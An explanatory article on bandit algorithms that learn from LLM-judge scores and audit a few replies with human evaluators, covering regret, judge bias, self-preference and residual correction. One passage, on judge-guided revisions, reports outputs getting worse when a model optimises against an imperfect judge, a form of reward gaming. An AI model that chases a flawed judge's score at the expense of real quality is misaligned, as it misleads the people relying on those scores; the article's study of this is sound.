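# Bandit algorithms that learn from LLM judges and query human evaluators selectively

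## What is the algorithm deciding, and who scores its choices?

A multi-armed bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of options, called arms, and learns which arms are good from the scores its choices receive. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler facing a row of them has to pick the next one knowing only what earlier plays paid. Bandit algorithms choose advertisements, news headlines and treatments in clinical trials, and more recently engineers have applied them to large language models (LLMs). *Multi-Armed Bandits Meet Large Language Models* (Bouneffouf and Feraud, 2025) surveys work in which each arm is a prompt and the reward is an automatic quality metric or a human rating.

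A website can log a click for free, but someone has to read a written answer to score it. Human readers are slow and expensive, so developers often use an LLM judge, a language model that reads an output and returns a score. The judge is cheap but makes mistakes. An algorithm that learns from a judge and can also query human evaluators must therefore decide which arm to try next and whether a particular output is worth a person's time.

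A support team might have five chatbot configurations to compare, which differ in their underlying model, prompt, tools and how readily they pass a customer to a person. An LLM judge scores every reply between 0 and 1. An expert can grade replies on the same scale, but only about fifty a day. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies nearly this situation, with example prices of $0.01 for a judge call and $0.20 for a human review. At those prices, scoring 10,000 replies would cost $100 with the judge and $2,000 with the expert, who would need 200 working days. For most teams, the delay would probably matter more than the money.

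### Exploration and regret

Each configuration is an arm. In the basic model in the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), every arm has a fixed but unknown distribution of rewards between 0 and 1. In each round the algorithm picks one arm, receives one reward from it, and learns nothing about what the other arms would have earned. This creates the exploration problem. If configuration A does well with its first three customers and configuration B does badly, an algorithm that always picks the arm with the better average may never try B again, even if B was just unlucky in those three conversations. But if B really is worse, giving it more customers lowers the total reward.

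Regret is the usual measure of what the team loses by choosing worse arms. An arm's gap is the best arm's mean score minus its own, and regret is the sum of the gaps over all choices. If the team sends 900 of 1,000 customers to the best configuration, 80 to one with a gap of 0.05 and 20 to one with a gap of 0.20, the regret is 4 + 4 = 8, the equivalent of losing eight perfect replies.

One way to explore is to try every arm equally often for a while and then commit to the winner. The textbook shows that even with a well-chosen trial period the guarantee for this method grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. Better methods let the scores so far decide where to explore. The best known is the upper-confidence-bound rule, UCB for short, which treats each arm as if it were as good as the data still plausibly allow, and picks the arm that looks best on that generous reading:

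$$\text{choose the arm } a \text{ with the largest} \quad \bar{\mu}_t(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2 \log T}{n_t(a)}}$$

Here $\bar{\mu}_t(a)$ is the arm's average score and $n_t(a)$ is the number of times the algorithm has tried it. The square root is the confidence radius, an allowance for luck that shrinks as trials accumulate. With $T$ = 1,000, a configuration that averages 0.80 over 400 replies has a radius of about 0.19 and a total of 0.99. One that averages 0.70 over 100 replies has a radius of about 0.37 and a total of 1.07, so it gets the next customer despite its lower average. An arm can therefore be chosen because it scores well or because it has been tried few times. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) shows that the regret of such a rule grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, though the multiplier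 gets large when the gaps are small.

Regret is the right measure when replies go to real customers and every weak one hurts somebody. A team testing on stored requests before launch instead wants to identify the best configuration while spending as little as possible and keeping the probability of a wrong choice at or below some chosen δ (say 5%). This task is called best-arm identification.

The two goals call for different exploration. An algorithm with very low regret avoids inferior arms, so it collects little evidence about the arms it would need to rule out. *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) quantifies this conflict with a lower bound on the error in the final recommendation that rises as the guaranteed regret during exploration falls. In another version of the problem, no single configuration is best for everybody, and the algorithm learns a policy that picks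 an arm for each request, perhaps one for refunds and another for technical faults.

### One round, step by step

So far, each round has consisted of a choice followed by a reward. Adding a judge and an expert gives a round more parts, and in the protocol of Ao and colleagues it runs as follows.

1. The algorithm chooses an arm, using everything it has recorded so far.
2. It draws a case, here one customer request, and runs the chosen configuration on it.
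3. The judge reads the reply and returns the judge score $F$, at cost $c_F$.
4. The algorithm sets an audit probability from the case, the judge score and the past record, and draws at random with that probability. If the draw calls for an audit, it pays a further $c_Y$ and sees the human score $Y$.
5. It records the scores and the audit probability, updates its estimates, and either stops or starts again.

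The algorithm receives the judge score after choosing a reply but before deciding whether to audit it, so it can focus its audits on replies whose judge scores look doubtful. It must make that decision without the human score. Ao and colleagues also require an audit floor, a minimum audit probability for every reply, because an algorithm that never audits some kind of reply can never measure the judge's error on it. The algorithm draws audits at random and records their probabilities because selective auditing distorts a plain average of the audited scores, and the recorded probabilities make it possible to correct the distortion.

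The total cost is $c_F$ times the number of rounds plus $c_Y$ times the number of audits. For 2,000 replies and 300 audits, the total is $20 + $60 = $80, compared with $420 if the expert reads every reply.

This protocol defines an arm's quality as its average human score over the cases it might be used on. If the judge gives a reply 0.9 and the expert gives it 0.4, the reply is worth 0.4, and the residual, the human score minus the judge score, is −0.5. Experts can be late, inconsistent or wrong, but that is a separate problem from the judge's errors. The judge's errors are dangerous mainly because they can be larger for some arms than for others, and can then put the arms in the wrong order.

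### Four arrangements of judge and human

The protocol above describes one arrangement, optional auditing, in which the judge scores every output and the algorithm can also pay for a human score. Ao and colleagues use it for best-arm identification and aim to keep the total cost low at a given error probability δ. It can also be used in a live system, where the aim is low regret with a limited number of audits. Lee and Kosorok (2026), in *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, set a hard budget, such as 500 human scores for 10,000 customers, and their algorithm receives each request before it picks an arm.

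*Gaussian Process Bandits for AI System Optimization with Selectively Verified Feedback* (Wu, 2026) presents a related model that also caps audits and whose arms are prompts, retrieval pipelines and agent configurations. The cheap signal in this model may only sort outputs into categories, without predicting their quality, and human checks give the algorithm useful information in only some of those categories.

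In another arrangement, a human scores every pull and the judge only supplies additional data. In the support example, an expert and the judge would both score every live reply, and the judge would also have scored a large stock of replies that each configuration produced for archived requests. *Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards* (Ji, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case. The algorithm can measure how closely the two scores correlate on live replies, then use the archived scores to check whether a configuration happened to receive easy requests and correct its average. This does not reduce the number of human scores per round, but it can lower regret, because more precise estimates mean fewer customers are sent to weak configurations. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (2026) similarly adds surrogate rewards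 to true feedback when choosing a model for each query. One of its two algorithms also keeps a separate learner that uses only true feedback, as a fallback for when the surrogates are too noisy to help.

In a third arrangement, each evaluation produces either a judge score or a human score, never both. Bandit researchers call this the multi-fidelity problem, where a fidelity is a level of accuracy with its own cost. Kandasamy, Dasarathy and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *The Multi-fidelity Multi-armed Bandit*, using the example of an advertisement that can be shown for an hour or, more cheaply, for a few minutes. A clickbait advertisement may do well in the short trial and badly in the long run, so they always measure an arm's value at the highest fidelity. Their method keeps regret small within a fixed budget, weighting the regret from each play by its cost.

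In *Optimal Multi-Fidelity Best-Arm Identification*, Poiani, Degenne and colleagues (2024) aim to minimize the expected total cost of identifying the best arm with an error probability of at most δ. *Multi-Fidelity Multi-Armed Bandits Revisited* (2023) studies both best-arm identification and regret minimization in one model.

All three works assume that the algorithm knows in advance how far the average of the cheap scores can be from the average of the expensive ones. Suppose the team knows that the judge's average for any configuration is within 0.10 of the human average. A configuration with a true judge average of 0.55 then has a human average of at most 0.65, so the team can drop it without an audit if another configuration is known to have a human average of 0.80. But a team with a new judge and new configurations rarely has such a bound, and an algorithm that buys only one of the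 two scores each time never directly observes a reply's residual. Optional auditing shows both scores for every audited reply, so the algorithm can learn the judge's error as it goes. This is a large practical advantage, and optional auditing also seems to describe LLM judging better, because a judge call costs so little that there is hardly any reason to skip it.

The last arrangement has no judge. The algorithm receives the reward of each arm it chooses, but it must accept a penalty to see that reward. In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) minimise the sum of ordinary regret and these penalties. With no penalty, this is the standard bandit problem. If the penalty for one observation is far larger than any gap between the arms' average rewards, the algorithm needs to find a good arm with very few observations, and the problem becomes close to best-arm identification.

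Adding observation fees to regret makes nearly equal arms expensive to compare. Telling apart two configurations with a gap of 0.02 takes on the order of 1/0.02², or 2,500, observations. In an ordinary bandit, each observation adds at most 0.02 to regret, or about 50 in all. With paid rewards, each also adds the full fee, however small the gap is. *Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025) identifies this as the point where the standard analysis no longer applies. Adding fees to regret also requires the team to decide how much service quality one expert review is worth, which is unnecessary with a fixed budget.

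*Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (2026) gives a regret bound that grows by a factor of $\sqrt{T/m}$ when the algorithm receives feedback on only $m$ of $T$ rounds. Seeing the reward in one round out of a hundred therefore makes the bound ten times as large as seeing it in every round.

### Where the problem came from

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi trace bandit problems to a 1933 paper by Thompson on clinical trials, in which a doctor has to choose a treatment for the next patient while still learning which treatment works. Robbins gave the problem its standard probabilistic form in 1952, and Lai and Robbins introduced upper confidence bounds in 1985. In all of this work, the learner saw the reward of the chosen arm without paying for it. *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning* (2024) credits a 2014 paper by Seldin and colleagues with the first study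 of bandits with paid observations. Krueger and colleagues, who first presented their work at a workshop in 2016, focused on human feedback. They argued that goals such as driving well in a busy city are hard to write down as a reward function, so a person may have to supply the rewards while the system acts, and that person's time costs money.

Statisticians have studied a related problem that has no arms, which is how to estimate one average from many unverified predictions and a few verified values. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, uses the verified values to correct the predictions and gives confidence intervals that remain valid even when the predictions are poor. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) lets the auditing adapt as results come in, and tests the method on judges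 with deliberate faults. In one test, every judge scored too high. In another, the correlation between the judges' errors was 0.82 instead of 0.16. In a third, the judges' relation to the quantity underlying their scores was reversed in about 8% of cases. The inference stayed valid in all three tests because its validity depends on the random audits and not on the judges' accuracy, although bad judges increase the number of human labels it needs.

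The judges themselves are the newest part. Chiang and Lee asked in July 2023 whether language models could be an alternative to human evaluation, and Zheng and colleagues studied LLMs as judges in the same year. Agreement has not followed. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a guide to good practice in LLM judging, cites Chiang and Lee's paper next to one from August 2025 with the title *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*

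Several of the papers that combine the three lines of research date from 2026. Ao and colleagues take the human-score correction from prediction-powered inference, the method for choosing arms from best-arm identification, and the cheap scores from an LLM judge. Ji and colleagues apply the same statistical idea to regret. Lee and Kosorok's paper appeared in October, and Wu compared a new design with theirs that same month.

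## What goes wrong when the judge's score is treated as the reward?

The cheapest way to run a bandit with an LLM judge is without human evaluators. An ordinary algorithm such as UCB treats the judge's score for each reply as the reward. Whether the algorithm finds the best configuration depends on what kind of mistakes the judge makes.

### Noise and bias

An LLM judge can give the same reply different scores on different calls, because a language model picks its words partly at random and the score depends on the reasoning it has just written. This variation is noise. Bias is the part of the error that stays the same from call to call. For one reply, the score on a single call is

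$$F = Y + b + \varepsilon$$

where $Y$ is the human score, $b$ is the bias and $\varepsilon$ is the noise, which averages zero over many calls. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $k$ calls has a mean squared error of $b^2 + \sigma^2/k$. Suppose the expert gives a reply 0.40, while the judge's scores scatter around 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.20. The root-mean-square error of a single call is 0.25. Averaging 100 calls brings it down to 0.151, and no number of calls will bring it below 0.15.

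Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, work out how best to spend a fixed number of judge calls on reducing the noise. They treat every prompt and its response as an arm, and they want the largest error over all these pairs to be small. Their algorithm, ROBIN, always re-scores the pair with the largest $\sigma_i^2/n_i$, where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the judge's scores for pair $i$ and $n_i$ is the number of calls it has had so far. After $B$ calls on $K$ pairs, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every estimate lies within

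$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sigma_i^2}{B}\,\log\frac{2K}{\delta}}$$

of the pair's true score. Suppose ten replies share 200 calls, and the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.30 on one reply and 0.10 on the other nine. With 20 calls each, the average for the noisy reply has a standard error of 0.067. ROBIN gives that reply about 100 calls and the others about 11 each, which brings every standard error to about 0.03. In practice nobody knows the variances beforehand, so a second version, ROBIN-HOOD, estimates them as it goes. In the experiments it needed almost half as many calls as the closest practical alternatives for the same worst-case error.

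The guarantee assumes that the noise around the true score has mean zero, so the "true score" is the judge's own long-run average. For the reply above, ROBIN would converge efficiently on 0.55, but the expert would still give it 0.40. Saha and colleagues find that their better estimates correlate more strongly with human ratings, so removing noise helps, but it doesn't remove the judge's bias.

Some current judges have little noise to remove. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five LLM judges compare the answers from 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons. Chatbot Arena is a website where users see answers from two anonymous systems and vote for the better one. Each judge gave its verdict three times on about 500 of these comparisons, and all three verdicts matched between 81% and 100% of the time, depending on the judge. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite never changed its verdict,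 so extra calls to it would have added no information. GPT-6 Luna was fairly consistent even at 81%, but its verdicts matched the human votes barely more often than chance.

A team can turn some of a judge's biases into noise by randomising. Judges that compare two answers may favour whichever comes first, and Han and Kim found that swapping the order changed the verdict in 11% to 22% of comparisons. If the team randomises the order, each configuration benefits equally often and the effect averages out. But the team cannot randomise which configuration wrote a reply, so a judge's bias toward one configuration's style stays in the scores.

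### When the judge reverses the ranking

In a bandit, luck in the draw of customers also averages out as an arm serves more of them. What remains is the arm's average bias, $b_a = E[F - Y \mid a]$, which is the average residual with its sign changed. If $\theta_a$ is the arm's average human score, then the gap that the judge reports between two arms is

$$(\theta_1 - \theta_2) + (b_1 - b_2)$$

If the judge overrates every configuration by 0.15, the second bracket is zero. The team will overestimate its service's quality but still choose the right configuration. The order of two configurations flips only when the worse one's bias exceeds the better one's by more than the true gap between them.

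This can happen with a judge that looks very good. Suppose an expert would mark 80% of configuration A's replies as successes and 76% of configuration B's. The judge passes every real success, but it also passes 10% of A's failures and 40% of B's, perhaps because B's failed replies are long, polite and confident.

| | Configuration A | Configuration B |
|---|---|---|
| Human success rate | 0.80 | 0.76 |
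| Failures that the judge passes | 10% | 40% |
| Judged success rate | 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.820 | 0.76 + 0.24 × 0.40 = 0.856 |
| Bias | 0.020 | 0.096 |
| Agreement between judge and expert | 98.0% | 90.4% |

The judge's biases favor B by 0.076, and A's true advantage is only 0.04, so B looks better by 0.036. A bandit that learns from this judge settles on B and loses about 0.04 successful conversations per customer, or roughly 400 over 10,000 customers. UCB's regret grows in proportion to the number of customers, whereas with the right reward it would grow only logarithmically. A more efficient algorithm does slightly worse because it shifts to B sooner.

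Collecting more judge scores also makes the mistake more likely. With 100 judged replies per configuration, B scores higher than A about 75% of the time. With 1,000, it does so almost 99% of the time, and the difference would probably be significant on any standard test. Human scores for the same 1,000 replies would put A ahead about 98% of the time.

A judge can rank the configurations correctly even when its biases toward them differ. If it passed 40% of failures from both, the judged rates would be 0.88 and 0.856. A would stay ahead, although its bias would be slightly smaller because it has fewer failures for the judge to pass. More generally, if a judge passes a share $s$ of successes and a share $f$ of failures whichever arm produced them, an arm with success rate $p$ gets a judged rate of $f + (s-f)p$. This preserves the ranking whenever $s$ is larger than $f$. The judge's errors also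 shrink the gap between arms, here from 0.04 to 0.024, so the bandit would need nearly twice as many scores to tell the two apart.

### Why judge scores alone cannot settle the matter

Ao and colleagues use a construction with two arms to prove that, in general, no algorithm can detect the judge's favouritism from the pattern of its scores.

The judge gives every reply from either arm a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. Arm 1's human score is 0.2 when the judge gives 0 and 1.0 when the judge gives 1, so it averages 0.6. Arm 2's human score is 0 when the judge gives 0 and 0.8 when the judge gives 1, so it averages 0.4. Arm 1 is therefore better. In a swapped world, where each arm follows the other's rule, the averages trade places and arm 2 is better.

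An algorithm that never audits receives only the judge's scores, which are fair coin flips for both arms in both worlds. Its data therefore have the same distribution in both worlds, and so does its final choice. Let $q$ be the probability that its final choice is arm 1. It errs with probability $1-q$ in the original world and $q$ in the swapped world, so its error probability is at least 1/2 in at least one of them.

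This argument holds for any number of judge scores. It also holds if the algorithm picks its arms adaptively and can stop at any time, because identical records lead to identical decisions at every step. Within each arm, the human score is a straight-line function of the judge score, so the judge-human correlation is exactly 1. A judge can therefore rank the replies of any one configuration perfectly while its scores give the team no information about which configuration is better. A single human score would reveal which of these two worlds the team is in.

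The theorem is a worst-case result that allows any relation between judge and human scores. A team can do better if it already has a bound on the judge's bias, as the multi-fidelity methods assume, but that bound has to come from outside the judge scores. A second judge would not supply it either, since both judges could give the same coin flips in both worlds.

### How well do judges agree with people?

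Only measurement can show how much arm-dependent bias judges have in practice. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues described how judges can favor answers because of their position or length, or because the judge wrote them. Studies from 2025 and 2026 find that judges' agreement with humans ranges from almost none to near-human levels, and much of the difference comes from the task.

LLM judges do well when the question is narrow. In *SciIntBench*, Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna (2026) asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 whether a model had refused or complied with a request for help with research misconduct. On 1,000 responses, the two judges agreed with the consensus of three people at a Cohen's kappa of 0.857 and 0.868, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The three people agreed with one another at 0.852 to 0.894.

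Giving the judge a correct answer to compare against also helps. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) had 54 judges and three trained annotators grade 1,994 answers as wrong, partly right or right against reference answers. The annotators' average kappa with one another was 0.801, and 27 of the judges agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed among themselves, or better.

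Han and Kim's judges are at the low end, with kappas of 0.05 to 0.30 against Chatbot Arena votes. Those figures somewhat overstate the problem, because each comparison had only a single user's vote, which may have reflected unusual tastes, and the sample left out human ties, so every tie a judge declared counted as a disagreement. Still, a vote for the better of two open-ended answers is much closer to what a support team wants to predict than a yes-or-no question about refusals is.

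None of these figures measures whether the judge's bias differs between arms. If the replies in the worked example came equally from A and B, the judge would agree with the expert 94.2% of the time and have a kappa of 0.81, slightly above the human benchmark in *Judge's Verdict*, but it would still choose the wrong configuration. Conversely, Han and colleagues describe a hypothetical judge that scores 0.3 points too low throughout. Its correlation with people is 0.95, but it fails their test because its kappa is only 0.45. A bandit could use that judge quite safely, as long as the judge marked every arm down by the same amount.

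Han and Kim made a more useful check by comparing each judge's ranking of the nine systems in their sample with the human ranking. The rankings from Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each differed from the human one on the equivalent of 2 of the 36 possible pairs. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 differed on about 6, and GPT-6 Luna on about 15. The larger and more expensive Anthropic models therefore did worse than the small one. Their preferences were further from those of Arena voters, which does not necessarily mean they were wrong about quality, but a bandit meant to please such users would perform worse either way.

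Human votes showed a clear winner in 23 pairs of systems. Haiku and Flash-Lite each picked the right system in 22 of them. Luna's scores gave a statistically significant result for 14 pairs, but favored the wrong system in 7 of those. These seven pairs are real examples of the problem with configurations A and B, where enough judge scores were collected to support a confident conclusion, but the conclusion was wrong.

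*CyclicJudge* (2026) compared how five judges ranked models on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn chat questions, and three different models came first depending on the judge. On another benchmark, MindEval, four of the five judges produced the same order. A team therefore cannot assume that a judge that did well on one task will do well on the next.

### Which outputs do judges overrate?

The most worrying errors for a bandit are those that consistently favor or penalize a particular arm. Self-preference is an obvious example, because a team comparing underlying models may well have the judge's own model among its arms. In the MT-Bench comparison, a Qwen model tied for first place when it was the judge but came last by consensus.

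*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) separated self-preference from real quality. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and then each model ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written them. The researchers compared the rank each answer got from its own model with the average rank it got from the other seven. Both ranks are for the same answer, so its quality cancels out. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. The effect persisted with and without a grading rubric, and was slightly weaker when the models' names were shown. It was about half as large in simulated consultations with patients. The study compared the models' rankings with each other and not with doctors' rankings, so it shows favouritism but not whose ranking was right.

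Self-preference also seems to depend on how subjective the task is. In Meguimtsop and colleagues' study, where the judges only had to recognise refusals, GPT-5.5 credited OpenAI's models with a refusal only 0.98 percentage points more often than Claude Opus 4.7 did.

A team could avoid self-preference by picking a judge from a company whose models it is not testing, but that judge can still favour some companies' models over others. In Han and Kim's data, Luna did not favour OpenAI's systems but strongly favoured Anthropic's, and all five judges rated the Mistral and Alibaba systems lower than the human voters did. Haiku, an Anthropic model, rated Anthropic's systems lower than the voters did.

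A judge's preference for certain lengths or formats can distort the reward when the arms are prompts, because one prompt may ask for thorough answers and another for short ones. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested fifteen judges and found that the cheap ones strongly preferred longer answers, while the frontier models did not. This is a problem for teams that use a judge because it is cheap. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the preference for length varies between model families, so a correction that works for one company's judge may fail for another's. Both papers recommend testing the particular judge.

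Judges also overrate outputs when they lack the information needed to detect the faults. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a system retrieved three passages about building costs and answered that they weren't enough to work out the price of adding a second floor, although one passage gave a price range. A judge that read only the answer found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs, but caught the mistake when given the passages. In a larger test, three judges had to distinguish faulty statements from good ones. Their balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 without the source text, where 0.5 is guessing, and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Using a more expensive judge did not make up for the missing text, even though the most expensive judges cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

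In the support example, a judge that can't see the refund policy or the customer's order would overrate a configuration that fluently invents refund rules, and it might underrate one that states the correct rules clumsily. Giving the judge those documents is probably the cheapest way to reduce arm-dependent bias, and a team should do it before paying for a better judge.

### Errors vary by case and judges share them

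Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran the same judges on nine sets of human-graded material, ranging from chemistry answers to essays by language learners. Gemini 3.8 Flash matched the human label on 79.6% of the health-conversation items and 29.8% of the essay items. Some of that drop comes from the scales, since the health items had two possible labels and the essays had several levels. But the judges were also much too harsh on the essays. People put 36.3% of the essay grades in the top two levels, and none of the three LLM judges put more than 4.2% there.

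Harshness of this kind does not harm a bandit if every arm handles the same mix of cases and the judge is equally harsh on all of them. Ao and colleagues write the bias as $b_k(x)$, a function of both the arm $k$ and the case $x$, because neither condition is safe to assume. For example, one configuration may write the kind of reply that the judge marks down only in cases about technical faults. A team that has checked its judge only on refund requests would miss this bias.

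Even judges that work very differently can make the same errors, which makes asking several of them less useful as a precaution. Rao and Callison-Burch compared ordinary LLM judges with Jev, a "decision model" that returns probabilities for the permitted answers and writes no reasoning. In the 84 cases where Jev was most confident and wrong by the human label, three LLM judges repeated its wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, against 50.3% if the errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated Jev's errors almost as often. Letting the judges vote did not reliably beat the best single judge.

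Some of these shared errors may be errors in the labels. Among the 72 cases with several human raters, the raters disagreed on 62. Han and Kim's results have the same problem. Their three low-cost judges all disagreed with the human vote on 15.8% of comparisons, compared with the 3.5% expected if their errors were independent, but a single unusual human vote can make three accurate judges all look wrong. When Han and Kim averaged many votes for each pair of systems, the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion out of 23. That is fairly reassuring for bandits, which depend on averages.

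In that study, how much a second judge helped depended on the first. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs and were right on 22, so neither added anything to the other. When Luna had to agree with either of them, 7 of the 8 shared conclusions were right, but the other 15 comparisons ended with no conclusion. A team without human scores cannot tell which situation it is in, because agreement between two good judges looks just like agreement between a good judge and a bad one. Han and Kim also cite an analysis by the Arena team in which twelve models judged 1,460 comparisons. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

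### Choosing the top score selects for judge error

With more than two arms, even modest biases are a problem, because the algorithm picks the arm with the highest judged score and a favourable bias raises an arm's score. Suppose ten configurations are equally good, and the judge's biases towards them are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05. The largest of ten such biases is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the judge overrates the winner by about 0.077 on average, even though it doesn't tend to overrate configurations in general. The figure would be 0.028 with two configurations and 0.125 with a hundred.

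If the configurations really are equally good, the choice does no harm, and the team is only disappointed that customers are less happy than the judge predicted. But suppose their true quality also varies, with a standard deviation of 0.05, independently of the bias. The top judged score will then be about 0.109 above the average, and half of that is judge error. The winner's true quality is about 0.054 above average, while that of the best of the ten is about 0.077 above, so the team loses about 0.023 per decision compared with choosing correctly.

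This resembles the winner's curse, in which the arm that looks best has usually been lucky. A bandit corrects for luck fairly well because it keeps sampling the leading arm, and a lucky average falls as more results come in. More samples don't remove the judge's bias, however, so the average of an overrated arm stays high. Adding more candidate prompts therefore carries a hidden risk when only the judge scores them, since each one is another chance to find something the judge overrates.

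The selection gets stronger when a system can produce new outputs in response to the judge instead of choosing from a fixed list of arms. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers using a judge's feedback, then checked the results with a program. On an instruction-following task, the original answers met 84% of the constraints. After revisions guided by a judge that could not see the instructions, they met 70%, and each further round made them worse. Telling the model to revise without any feedback raised the figure from 84% to 87%, and giving it an accurate list of the failures raised it to 90%. The judge in the main experiment was unusually uninformed, but one that saw the user's request and lacked only the constraints did nearly as much harm. Revised answers were also worse than the originals on question answering, while the loss on arithmetic was too small to distinguish from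 chance.

Kumar and colleagues relate this to a known pattern in training, where optimising a model against an imperfect reward model can make it worse at the real task. The problem is much milder for a bandit with five fixed configurations, because it can lose no more than the gap between the best and worst of them. A system that rewrites its own outputs or prompts, however, is not restricted to a fixed set of options.

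### QueryBandits: a reward that is mostly a judge

Some teams have trained bandits on judge scores anyway, with good results. Cho, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *No One Size Fits All*, built QueryBandits to reduce false answers from a language model by rewording the question first. Its five arms are ways of doing this: paraphrase the question, simplify it, resolve vague references, add detail, or define technical terms. For each question, a language model records whether each of 17 linguistic features is present, such as specialised vocabulary. The bandit uses these features to choose an arm, GPT-4o answers the reworded question, and the bandit receives the reward

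$$r = 0.6\,s_{\text{judge}} + 0.3\,s_{\text{fuzzy}} + 0.1\,s_{\text{BLEU}}$$

The first term is 1 if an LLM judge, given a reference answer, considers the answer correct, and 0 if not. The other two measure how closely the answer's wording matches the reference. They are included partly because a reward that was nearly always 0 or 1 gave the bandit too little to learn from. The combined score gives near misses partial credit.

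Cho and colleagues checked the reward against 1,000 human-labeled answers. It had an ROC-AUC of 0.973, which means a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher reward than a randomly chosen incorrect one 97.3% of the time. They also used human labels to choose the three weights. Moving the judge's weight by 0.2 in either direction changed the result by less than half a percent, so the tuning probably did not inflate the result much. Other judge models agreed on about 90% of the correctness labels.

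The best version of the bandit raised average accuracy over 16 test scenarios from 0.681, with no rewording, to 0.766. No single way of rewording did better than 0.682 when applied to every question. The bandit also beat the original wording on 87.5% of questions, but this was measured with the same reward it was trained on. The questions favoured the method because Cho and colleagues kept only those that GPT-4o answered correctly as originally written but got wrong in one to three of five reworded versions. On the original benchmark questions, rewording rarely helped, and the bandits mostly learned to leave the wording alone.

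Judge bias could explain the whole improvement only if it differed by more than 0.08 between reworded and original questions, which seems unlikely given that the judge had a reference answer for every question and an ROC-AUC of 0.973. But a very small arm-dependent bias could change the order of the top three algorithms, which scored 0.766, 0.764 and 0.763. The researchers could use the 1,000 human labels to help measure such a bias by sorting them by arm and comparing the average residuals, since a pooled ROC-AUC can be high even when the judge scores one kind of rewording too generously.

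## How can a few human evaluations correct the judge?

A team that knows an arm's average residual can correct the judge's average for that arm, because the mean human score equals the mean judge score plus the mean residual:

$$E[Y \mid a] = E[F \mid a] + E[Y - F \mid a]$$

This holds for any judge because the two $F$ terms cancel. In the earlier example, configuration A had a judged success rate of 0.820 and a mean residual of −0.020, which gives its true rate of 0.80. Configuration B had 0.856 and −0.096, which gives 0.76, so A is ahead again. Judge calls are cheap enough for the team to estimate the judged rate very precisely, so it needs the expert only to estimate the mean residual.

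### Auditing at random

The simplest way to estimate the mean residual is to give every reply the same chance of an audit. This is the setting of *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023). If the judge alone scores $N$ replies, and both the judge and the expert score another $n$ from the same stream, the estimate of the mean human score is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (Y_j - F_j)$$

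and an approximate 95% confidence interval extends

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{Y-F}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_F}{N}}$$

to either side, where $\sigma^2_{Y-F}$ is the variance of the residuals and $\sigma^2_F$ that of the judge scores. An interval from the $n$ human scores alone would have $\sigma^2_Y/n$ under the square root. With a large $N$, the judge therefore helps if the residuals vary less than the human scores do.

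For configuration B, the judge and expert agree on 90.4% of replies, so most residuals are zero. The residuals have a standard deviation of 0.29, compared with 0.43 for the human scores. Suppose the judge scores 10,000 replies from each configuration and the expert audits 300 more from each. The corrected estimates will put A ahead by 0.04 on average, with a margin of error of about 0.038. Without the judge, the same 600 human scores would give a margin of 0.066, which is too wide to rule out a tie.

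Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that survey statisticians already knew this formula as the difference estimator, and they extend the idea to other quantities, such as medians and regression coefficients.

### Why averaging the audited scores fails

Teams often want to audit some replies more than others, such as those the judge scored low. The audited replies are then not a representative sample, so their unweighted average score can be badly wrong as an estimate for all replies.

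In Ao and colleagues' construction, one arm has a judge score of 0 or 1 with equal chance and a corresponding human score of 0.2 or 1.0, so its true mean is 0.6. If a team trying to catch failures audits 90% of the replies the judge scored 0 but only 10% of those it scored 1, then out of 1,000 replies the expert will read about 450 worth 0.2 and 50 worth 1.0. Those scores average (90 + 50)/500 = 0.28. If the team audits a second arm's replies at the same rate regardless of judge score, and that arm's true mean is 0.4, it will average about 0.4 and wrongly appear better.

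More audits do not help. If the algorithm audits each reply with a probability $\pi(F)$ that depends on its judge score, Ao and colleagues show that the plain average settles on

$$\frac{E[\pi(F)\,Y]}{E[\pi(F)]}$$

which equals the true mean only if the audit probability is uncorrelated with the human score.

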